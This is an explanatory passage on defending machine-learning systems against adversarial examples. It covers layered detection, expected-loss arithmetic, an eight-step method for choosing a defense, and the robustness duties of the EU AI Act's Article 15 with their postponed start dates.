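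Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and Apruzzese and colleagues point out that an attacker must get past all of them. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries. Each layer combines machine learning with other methods, and few messages reach the deep-learning models at the end. The system also delays its response and bases it on several layers, so attackers learn little about what gave them away.

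Human review works well against small perturbations. It is most affordable when an operator reserves it for decisions where a mistake would be expensive, such as large transfers.

Retraining a model can stop an existing adversarial example from working. If a company replaces its model every three months and an attacker finds a working example at a random time, the next replacement is about six and a half weeks away on average. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) makes a similar argument about intrusion detectors whose models keep changing. But old examples may still work on the new model, so the company should test them on it.

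Because the three terms multiply, modest measures can together greatly reduce the expected loss. If 1 in 10,000 of a bank's predictions is an attack, a third of attacks succeed and each success costs $9,000, the expected loss is 30 cents per prediction.

1. A payment limit that reduces the cost of a success to $3,000 lowers the expected loss to 10 cents.
2. A second check that stops two-thirds of the remaining successful attacks lowers it to 3.3 cents.
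3. Identity checks that deter half of the attackers lower it to 1.7 cents.

These measures also reduce the value of a robust model. Suppose a robust model stopped every attack but lost 7.59 points of accuracy, the average for CIFAR-10. Before the measures, it would be worth using if an ordinary error cost less than about $3.95. Afterwards, that limit would fall to about 22 cents.

### Choosing a defense step by step

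Raff and colleagues recommend assessing the risk, making the most exposed models more robust and reducing risk outside the model. Their advice is for governments and their suppliers, banks and other valuable targets, and companies whose models other businesses build on. NIST's 2025 catalogue helps with the details because it classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Together with the evidence on broken defenses, these sources suggest the following order:

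1. Name the likely attackers and what each would gain. A fraudster wants money, while a competitor may want a copy of the model.
2. List the cheapest ways to get it, including those that don't involve fooling the model. If a forged license is enough, improving the face matcher will not help.
3. Write down what the attacker knows, what they can change and how many attempts they get. Assume white-box access if the model runs on customers' devices or if someone may have stolen it.
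4. Estimate how often attacks happen, how many succeed and what a success costs. An audit of random predictions helps with the first. Then calculate the break-even point.
5. Add the cheaper measures, starting with whichever lowers the expected loss most for its price, and repeat the calculation.
6. If the remaining risk justifies it, choose a defense for the threat from step 3. NIST lists adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the approaches to evasion that have held up best. Smoothing or verification makes sense if the attacker really has to stay within a budget and the operator needs a guarantee.
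7. Test the whole system with attacks designed for it, as well as with blurred logos, cropping and other simple tricks. The CERT Coordination Center recommends public attack toolkits, which are a reasonable start but cannot replace adaptive attacks.
8. Repeat the process after a data theft, a new kind of attack or a change in how people use the model.

An operator may find at step 2 or step 5 that they don't need a robust model. An operator who starts with step 6 may end up defending against changes that no attacker would make.

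### Where the law requires protection

Some operators cannot decide on cost alone. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. Where appropriate, these systems must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples and data poisoning, both of which the article names.

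The article does not prescribe a particular defense, and its requirements depend on the circumstances and the risks, so access limits and a second check may count toward compliance. It also requires accuracy, so a provider can't ignore how adversarial training affects accuracy for ordinary users. But a provider who did nothing because attacks seemed too rare to justify the cost could still break the law, especially if other people would bear the losses.

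These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices.
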